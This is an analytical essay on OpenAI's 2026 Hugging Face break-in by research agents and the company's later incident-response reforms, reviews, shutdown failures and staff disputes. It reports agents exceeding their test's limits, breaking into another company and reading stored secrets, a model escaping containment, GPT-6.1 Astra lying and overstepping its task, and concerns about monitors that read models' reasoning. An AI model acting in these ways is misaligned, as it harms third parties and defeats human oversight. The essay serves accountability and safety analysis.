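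OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much its staff should have understood at the time. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day that they "should have". The second version is fairer to outsiders, because the signals included agents doing exactly what the test environment was meant to prevent.

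### The new rules for escalating and stopping

In the technical report OpenAI promised four changes to how it responds when a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend:

- Severity triggers. A written list will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Examples include attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
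- An escalation protocol. Someone will assess each warning, whether it comes from an automated monitor or an employee, and pass it to the right people.
- Named response teams. OpenAI will specify which security, safety and other teams must take part.
- Decision rights. OpenAI will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

The triggers address the responders' failure to recognise the problem on 27 June. The list would have included unauthorised coordination between agents, so responders would not have had to work out for themselves whether it mattered. The protocol and the named teams address the failure to tell the leaders. The decision rights cover restarting agents as well as halting them, which matters because OpenAI's responders stopped the agents in early July but let them restart too soon.

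OpenAI also introduced a more specific rule for its new monitoring system, which pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Paged responders have the authority to stop the experiments concerned. Uber's reform after the Tempe crash was weaker because employees could request a suspension, but someone else made the decision.

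On 27 June, responders seem to have asked whether the activity was serious enough to justify a stop, and decided it was not. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would instead ask whether the alarm was false. They already knew it was genuine, so they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

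The rule should also reduce the blame for a needless halt, which deterred the responder in the earlier illustration. A responder who pauses the system because half an hour has passed is following instructions, so a manager annoyed about the lost work has to object to the rule instead of blaming the responder. This works only if false alarms are fairly rare. If they come every night, staff will get used to dismissing them in less than 30 minutes, and normalisation of deviance will begin again.

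Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) estimates it at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Researchers who are short of computing power will therefore always have a reason to ask for exemptions. OpenAI requires monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so researchers would have to ask openly rather than get an exemption by default.

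The plan's main weakness, as of August, was that much of it was not yet in place. The technical report lists the four changes under the heading "Changes made", but then describes what the protocol "will" do and a framework that OpenAI "is developing". The tool for quickly shutting down evaluations was also still planned or in development, as was a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page. A company can reasonably take more than five weeks to write good rules, but until OpenAI finishes them, an on-call responder is in much the same position as in June, except for the 30-minute rule.

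### The slowdown in August

OpenAI stopped much more than ExploitGym. Immediately after the incident, it paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Staff then examined each kind of work before allowing it to resume. According to the post of 18 August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff ran smaller ones to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

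OpenAI also slowed down because, on the evening of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

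OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks quoted by thezvi. OpenAI says the security work came at "great cost" and delayed its research. It has not published a figure, but idle computing clusters are expensive, and competitors were not pausing. This is reasonable evidence that senior leaders were willing to stop once they understood the problem.

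The August pauses are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in another situation like that of 27 June. Its leaders had weeks to decide on the pauses and a public scandal to justify them, whereas an on-call responder would have minutes to decide, with incomplete information and before any scandal. The company had also shown before August that it could halt a model when the right people saw the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff testing a long-running model internally saw new kinds of failure and paused access. They restored limited access only after building new tests and monitoring from what they had learned. OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had been inside Hugging Face.

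The two cases differ most in how OpenAI restarted. In the internal trial, staff treated the model's behaviour as the problem to fix, whereas on 5 July they treated a server as the problem. The responders may have been just as careful in the second case, but a security team naturally looks for security holes, and the people who understood model behaviour were apparently not involved.

### September: a shutdown that failed and a model that OpenAI cancelled

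The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an internal research model got around the restrictions on its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. An alert went out within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

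The time from alert to stop was less than half what it had been on 19 July, but still about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts. A model leaving a restricted environment would seem to belong in that category. The published account does not explain what the person who acknowledged the alert did next. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, the automation created the same problem as in Uber's test car, where a person stopped watching because a machine usually dealt with things. A simple remedy would be to require whoever acknowledges an alert to confirm that the run has ended.

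Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites over the summer. Within hours it announced its second pause in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI linked it to the escape of 20 September and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again.

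The conditions for restarting were much better than in July. TechSpot reported that OpenAI would first confirm that its fixes worked and have testers try to defeat them. It would not resume training the model that had escaped, but planned to start a new run with improved training. The July repair failed because OpenAI fixed the server and then ran a model with the same tendencies on it, and the new plan deals with that problem. But the pause came at least five days after the escape, and other models could presumably carry on during that time.

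On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

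The cancellation is good evidence that pressure to ship did not always determine OpenAI's decisions. The company had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more in the week before the cancellation became public, yet it gave up a better product only weeks before launch. Jackson credited the company for this but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company under more financial strain, or with different leaders, might release the model despite the same test results.

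A decision not to release a model also does not prevent incidents like the one in July, when the harm occurred during testing by staff. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that led the break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra likewise had to run inside OpenAI before anyone could discover that it was deceptive. The ability to end a run quickly matters most in internal testing, and a week before the cancellation, ending one had taken two and a half hours.

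OpenAI has become more open about such episodes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September the company acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an earlier case in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and promised rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Later that month OpenAI published several incident reports, including the one on the failed shutdown.

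The public evidence available by December 2026 supports a mixed verdict on the remedies:

| Remedy | Step it should improve | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that pages staff | Notice | Worked within 15 minutes on 20 September |
| Severity triggers | Recognise | In development in August |
| Escalation protocol and named teams | Report | Promised in August |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless the alarm is false | Decide | In force by August; apparently missed on 20 September |
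| Automatic shutdown | Carry out the halt | Failed on 20 September |
| Decision rights over restarts | Restart | Promised in August; strict conditions announced for the September pause |

It is unclear whether OpenAI had finished the written rules by December. The September pause suggests that its leaders had learned to ask harder questions before restarting. It is much less certain that an on-call responder would now stop a suspicious run early on a Sunday morning without waiting for those leaders or for a shutdown system that might not work.

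## What the reviews of the Hugging Face incident examined

OpenAI's technical report and the outside review by METR and Redwood Research both describe in detail what the agents did, but neither was meant to explain why people did not stop them. OpenAI also announced its new rules without explaining why its staff had let the agents continue in May, June and July. A postmortem of the kind Google and Etsy write would explain this, so that the new rules could address the cause.

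### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI wrote that the report "focuses on the technical lessons learned" and that the company was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing.

The investigators reconstructed the agents' actions almost to the minute. They traced the first file that an agent left on the package service to 07:59 UTC on 20 April, and the creation of two administrator accounts to 20:28 and 20:37 on 26 June. But the report's table of key events has no entries between 23:01 that night and 29 June, so it omits the alert of 27 June and the advice not to stop the run. OpenAI covers those elsewhere in three sentences, without giving the time of day or a reason. OpenAI also published a shorter summary with a timeline of 16 events, 13 of them about the agents. It leaves out the sighting in late May, the advice of 27 June and the decision to restart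 on 7 July.

A company can have respectable reasons for writing a report this way. Other companies use the same package software and needed to know about its flaws. Engineers can reconstruct computer logs in five weeks, but interviewing everyone involved fairly may take longer. OpenAI also had to consider lawsuits and prosecutors. It hired outside security experts, including the firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep the work confidential if someone sues, though OpenAI has not given that as its reason.

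In July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, it promised a thorough review overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An internal group of safety leaders also examined the investigation and the planned remedies. OpenAI has not said what either body concluded about the decisions in June and July.

OpenAI also does not appear to have published the separate review of its response by early December 2026. It never promised to publish it, and wrote only that the work would "inform additional improvements".

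OpenAI has come closest to a finding in a remark on its page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In the September version, the company wrote that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue" but had since concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Treating the problem mainly as a security issue may also explain the narrow repair in early July. But the remark describes how the company as a whole saw the incident after the break-in, so it does not show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

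### Three investigators and six days

The outside reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question.

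OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the evidence came from 7 July onwards. That period included the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but none of the seven questions was about the people who made these decisions. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies, so METR could not assess whether the new rules were likely to work.

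| Question | OpenAI's accounts | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Detailed, from April to July | Detailed, mostly 7–13 July |
| Why did they do it? | Partly explained, including the role of training | Detailed on their reasoning; training excluded |
| Why did nobody stop the run on 27 June? | Advice recorded, no reason given | Not asked |
| Who approved the restart, and on what evidence? | Not stated | Not asked |
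| Will the remedies work? | Remedies described | Excluded |

Within these limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For their first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out in a draft that this collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back to examine 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how much was still missing, they took 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents'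 activity on the board.

The larger collection corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, but it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had stopped at the original two-day visit, METR would have published a less detailed and less accurate report.

METR described the limits of its review at length. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in.

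These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report did not acknowledge, and it wrote that OpenAI had not. The acknowledged removals include some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

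### What the critics wanted

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found "good prosaic stuff" in OpenAI's plans but wanted to know how its employees had reasoned (*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026). A day later, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture" (*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026).

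Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI teams had seen the message board more than once, including in May, and "decided not to interfere". That goes further than OpenAI's account, in which on-call staff advised against a stop in June, but a team only observed the message board in May. He may be right, but readers tend to assume the worst when a company publishes what its employees saw and leaves out what they thought. They might have judged OpenAI less harshly if it had explained its employees' reasoning.

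Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its technical report, according to CyberScoop.

Other critics focused on the outside review. OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* excerpts an opinion piece whose headline called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The news site Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

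A review is arguably not independent if the company under review sets the dates, supplies the evidence and can strike out passages. METR partly conceded this, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Such relationships can also be fragile. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed METR's contact at the company in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information.

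OpenAI can fairly answer some of this criticism by pointing to its openness. Platformer pointed out that nobody required the company to publish so much detail and that it let the outside researchers in voluntarily. OpenAI also did not prevent METR from publishing an embarrassing report, which described roughly 700 agents joining an attack on another company. If OpenAI attracts more criticism for its openness than a competitor does for staying silent, other companies will conclude that it is safer to stay silent.

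A company willing to publish embarrassing facts about its models may still be less willing to publish them about its managers. METR's review provides no evidence either way, because the questions METR set out to answer did not cover managers.

### An earlier postmortem that explained a decision

OpenAI had already published a more revealing postmortem about a less serious incident. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, describes how the company decided to release it.

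OpenAI's evidence had been mixed. The model did well in automated tests and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users trying a new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who tried the model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have settled the matter. It went with the automated and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and wrote that this "was the wrong call".

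OpenAI also gave a technical explanation. It had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a reward in training, which probably weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. That explanation is enough for an engineer to correct the training, but it leaves out that testers had sensed a problem before the launch and that OpenAI had given good metrics more weight than the testers' unease. If OpenAI decided the same way again, it could release another bad model, even one whose fault had nothing to do with flattery.

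OpenAI promised to start treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can check later decisions against this promise. In September 2026, 16 months after making it, OpenAI acted consistently with it by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests.

A similar account of 27 June would be valuable because the right remedy depends on why the responders acted as they did. A clearer list of warning signs would help responders who thought the agents were just doing the test, but not those who were worried and lacked the authority to stop the agents or feared blame. The responders may also have warned someone who did nothing, in which case the problem lay further up the company.

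OpenAI's reforms address several of these possibilities. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot tell which reform matters most or whether OpenAI has overlooked the main cause.

The GPT-4o postmortem also has gaps, since it does not identify who made the final decision or discuss whether competition had made OpenAI reluctant to delay. That mistake was easier to admit, because no agent had broken into another company and the people responsible were those who approve products, not a few employees on duty one weekend. OpenAI could protect the employees on duty during the Hugging Face incident by describing their reasoning without naming them, as a blameless postmortem would. Legal risk is a weaker excuse than it looks, because Cruise published its lawyers' detailed account of who knew what while the Justice Department was still investigating.

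### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, the day before its investigators first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. Under the proposal, AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

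METR uses "root causes" mainly to mean whatever in a model's training or circumstances produced the behaviour. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. They would try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough investigations could also include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how that part affected the model.

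METR received only part of this at OpenAI:

| METR's proposal | METR's review at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts | Had slightly over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers |
| Search the training data | Origins in training were out of scope |
| Assess the planned remedies | Out of scope |
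| Take weeks or months | Had six days at OpenAI's offices |

A full investigation of this kind would go much deeper than the August review, but it might still not explain the restart of 7 July. The questions The Decoder lists cover how the agents reasoned and which safeguards were active, but not why employees who saw the warning signs let the agents continue. METR could easily add that question, since it already wants to interview staff.

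Air-accident investigators ask such questions routinely. After Uber's crash in Tempe, the NTSB, which investigates air accidents and road crashes in the United States, examined Uber's staffing and supervision as closely as the car's software. The agency also has powers that METR lacks. METR's proposal depends on AI companies agreeing to it, but the NTSB is responsible by law for investigating civil aviation accidents and does not need an airline's invitation. It can subpoena documents and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, but the agency reaches its own conclusions and decides what to publish.

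Congress funds the NTSB. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does use free computing from them, including an estimated $400,000 worth during its review at OpenAI. This was not a fee, and METR had no profit to protect, but OpenAI limited how much text the investigators could analyse per minute. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last, which helped them greatly, but it could have refused.

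Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony about serious AI incidents and work with outside experts such as METR. According to Common Dreams, they argued that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

Such a body might be slow. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, whereas METR published its findings about six weeks after the agents' last major attack on Hugging Face. AI companies replace their models so quickly that a report that takes 20 months could arrive too late to help. METR's proposal partly addresses this by allowing a narrow investigation to establish the basic facts, followed by a fuller one. The first could rely on a company's cooperation, as METR did, but the second would have to establish why people let a run continue, and investigators may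 need the power to compel answers.

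## Employees who raised concerns at OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident nor METR's review covered what OpenAI's staff had told executives beforehand. Employees have since disclosed some of this to journalists or in public resignations.

### Two e-mails about monitoring

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of what they could do. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them on 29 September 2026, in an article republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

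OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary of The New York Times article on the Straits Times' website. As summarised, the reply does not dispute the e-mails or explain the executives' decision.

The executives read the warning and rejected it. Their stated reason is a plain example of shipping pressure, meaning pressure on staff to release or finish by a date. But monitoring can run alongside a test, so they could have done both, though monitoring would have taken engineers' time and a good deal of computing power.

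The employees had identified a real gap, because OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the evaluation that led to the break-in. It is less clear whether they were worried about the models involved in the break-in. The executives were talking about models due for release, but most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Like Robbie Miller at Uber, the two employees noticed a problem, understood it and told people with the power to act. Uber's executives had five days to respond before the fatal crash, and OpenAI's had months. Still, journalists mostly hear about the warnings that came true. Executives at a large company presumably receive many safety complaints, most of which are not followed by a disaster, and a fair judgement of how OpenAI handles warnings would have to include those.

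The newspaper also found that independent security researchers had discovered flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and customers' chat logs. The researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. A company that is slow to act on warnings from both insiders and outsiders probably has a problem with how it handles reports.

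In August 2026, Wired reported on pressure to ship at OpenAI and on the dissolution of its Preparedness team, which the company set up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. Other teams can take over a dissolved safety team's tests, but there may no longer be a manager whose job is to keep launch deadlines from cutting those tests short.

### Earlier disputes, in 2024

OpenAI's superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. Both men left in May 2024 and the team disbanded, though OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike wrote that OpenAI should devote much more of its capacity to security, monitoring and similar work. The company answered that it did not yet know when it would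 reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

Former employees also said that OpenAI had required people who resigned to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Some people's shares were worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after they became public. The same former employees said that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security.

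In June 2024 current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced. They wanted companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to punish anyone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing them. OpenAI had just formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, and two years later three dismissed researchers wrote to it.

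### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

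OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation for the dismissals on 9 October, writing that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company also described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

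The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In it, they deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. They and OpenAI are the only sources for most of what follows.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's explanation |
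|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's e-mail | She had been given access for recruiting and asked for its removal, but the IT department did not remove it |
| Balesni | None described in the letter | He was negotiating safety commitments between companies, with senior leaders' knowledge, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

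Wang gave the most specific explanation. She said the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, with nothing to show whose they were. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to remove her access. Forlini reported that Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation. The head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

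The three also responded to rumours. They denied leaking a story that The Information published on 1 September about a technique behind the Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. They said the story had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. Another rumour concerned a shared board-level memo. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

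Korbak and colleagues feared most for the people still at the company. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside investigators less access. On 12 September Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and the three asked the company to keep that promise.

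They also asked OpenAI not to build models that are harder to monitor than its current ones. A system that reads a model's written reasoning can raise an alarm only if the reasoning shows what the model is really doing, and the three wrote that it was already doing so less reliably. If this monitoring fails, an on-call responder with full authority to stop a run might never receive the alert.

### Why outsiders cannot yet decide between the accounts

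The accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear". The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing policies as it went along. Documents could settle this, but OpenAI had published none of the following when it defended the dismissals in October:

- what information each person supposedly mishandled, and who received it
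- the policies in force at the time
- what the researchers' managers knew and had approved
- how OpenAI treated other employees who had done similar things

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, thought the company had disclosed too little. He did not believe safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret they liked, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. For instance, "sensitive information" would cover both a list of harmless technical details and a set of unreleased model designs.

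Some of what the researchers say is compatible with OpenAI's account. Korbak himself says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and someone whose job is to talk to an investigator can still send that investigator something he should not. If Wang has described her e-mail access accurately, it would be a surprisingly small reason to dismiss anyone, but OpenAI alleges several violations and has not said how many were hers. ABC News reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three because they put safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. No one has published direct evidence of that motive.

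Both sides could be partly right, since an employer can discover a real breach of policy and punish it more severely because the employee has been a nuisance. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI handled comparable cases. If it routinely dismissed people for the same breach, retaliation would look much less likely.

OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, and a dismissed employee has reason to give a favourable account of their own conduct. Neither the company's silence nor the detail in the researchers' accounts is therefore strong evidence of what happened.

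Their former colleagues, much like the public, know that three people who worked on safety, two of them on the Hugging Face investigation, lost their jobs abruptly, but they may know little about why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee used to think sending METR a useful document carried a 1% risk of dismissal, and now thinks the risk is 10%. The document is as useful as before, but the employee has more reason not to send it. This is true whether the three were guilty or innocent, because the employee cannot tell which of their actions to avoid, and so the safe choice is to avoid anything similar.

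OpenAI therefore has a reason to publish clearer rules even if its own account is correct. If employees know that the offence was, for example, sending unreleased code to an outsider, they can keep discussing test results with METR. The three researchers asked for much the same thing when they urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company could do this without revealing anything about the three.

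It is not known how many employees have become more cautious. Most of the evidence that employees are afraid comes from the dismissed researchers, who had an interest in emphasising that fear. OpenAI's staff had not been timid as a group, since 394 of them, by the researchers' count, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to contact an outside investigator or tell a manager that a run should stop.

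### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report, which did not connect the two events. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

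He explained his decision in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He concluded that "the time for trial and error is over", according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

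Robinson thought that an AI laboratory should run like a nuclear power plant or a busy airport, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person pressing the wrong button cannot cause a disaster. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He mainly recommended that AI companies borrow much more from industries that already know how to manage such dangers, and that, before building markedly stronger systems, they develop the science needed to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He expected the pressure for this to come from outside the companies, because people inside were too rushed to consider major changes.

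OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that nobody can foresee in a laboratory all the ways people will use or misuse a model. Releasing models gradually exposes problems while the models are still fairly weak, and the company can use what it learns to make later ones safer. It also gives governments and the public time to adapt to modest changes. If a company worked in secret for years and then released a far more powerful model, nobody would have had that practice, however careful the company's internal tests were.

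The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update became obvious only once people were using it. Some testers had felt uneasy beforehand, so more planning might have caught the problem, though planning can't catch everything.

The argument works best for failures that are small, visible and reversible. Suppose OpenAI learns enough from its mistakes to halve the number of serious failures with each new generation of models, but each failure does four times as much harm as in the last generation. The expected harm would still double every generation. This example uses invented numbers, and the real ones could be better or worse, but it shows that Robinson can be right about the danger even if OpenAI is right that it learns from experience. The two sides disagree about whether the harm from each failure is growing faster than the company is learning to prevent failures.

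The Hugging Face incident is an awkward case for both because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so gradual release to customers neither caused the break-in nor could have warned of it. Robinson's criticism still applies more broadly, because OpenAI took a similar approach to its internal tests, as the restart of 7 July showed.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also needs some care, because the nuclear industry learned a great deal from accidents, including Chernobyl. A well-run plant is better at learning from small faults before they become large ones, and at having a second safeguard ready when the first fails. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, a failure Robinson also cited, the company had no adequate backup of the kind a reactor operator would expect.

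Reactors also have the advantage that engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate how much protection a reactor needs. AI companies cannot yet do that for their models, so copying the procedures of a nuclear plant would leave a large part of the problem unsolved. Robinson acknowledges this in the second recommendation, which would be much harder to carry out than the first. A company can hire a former airline safety manager this month, but nobody knows how long it would take to develop the science or how a company would recognise that it had enough.

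According to Tuoi Tre News, OpenAI replied that it does not let its models' abilities outgrow its capacity to control and protect them, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. OpenAI had just paused training again and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which partly supports this claim. But its pauses had followed serious incidents, and Robinson's complaint was that the company improves its safeguards after something goes wrong.

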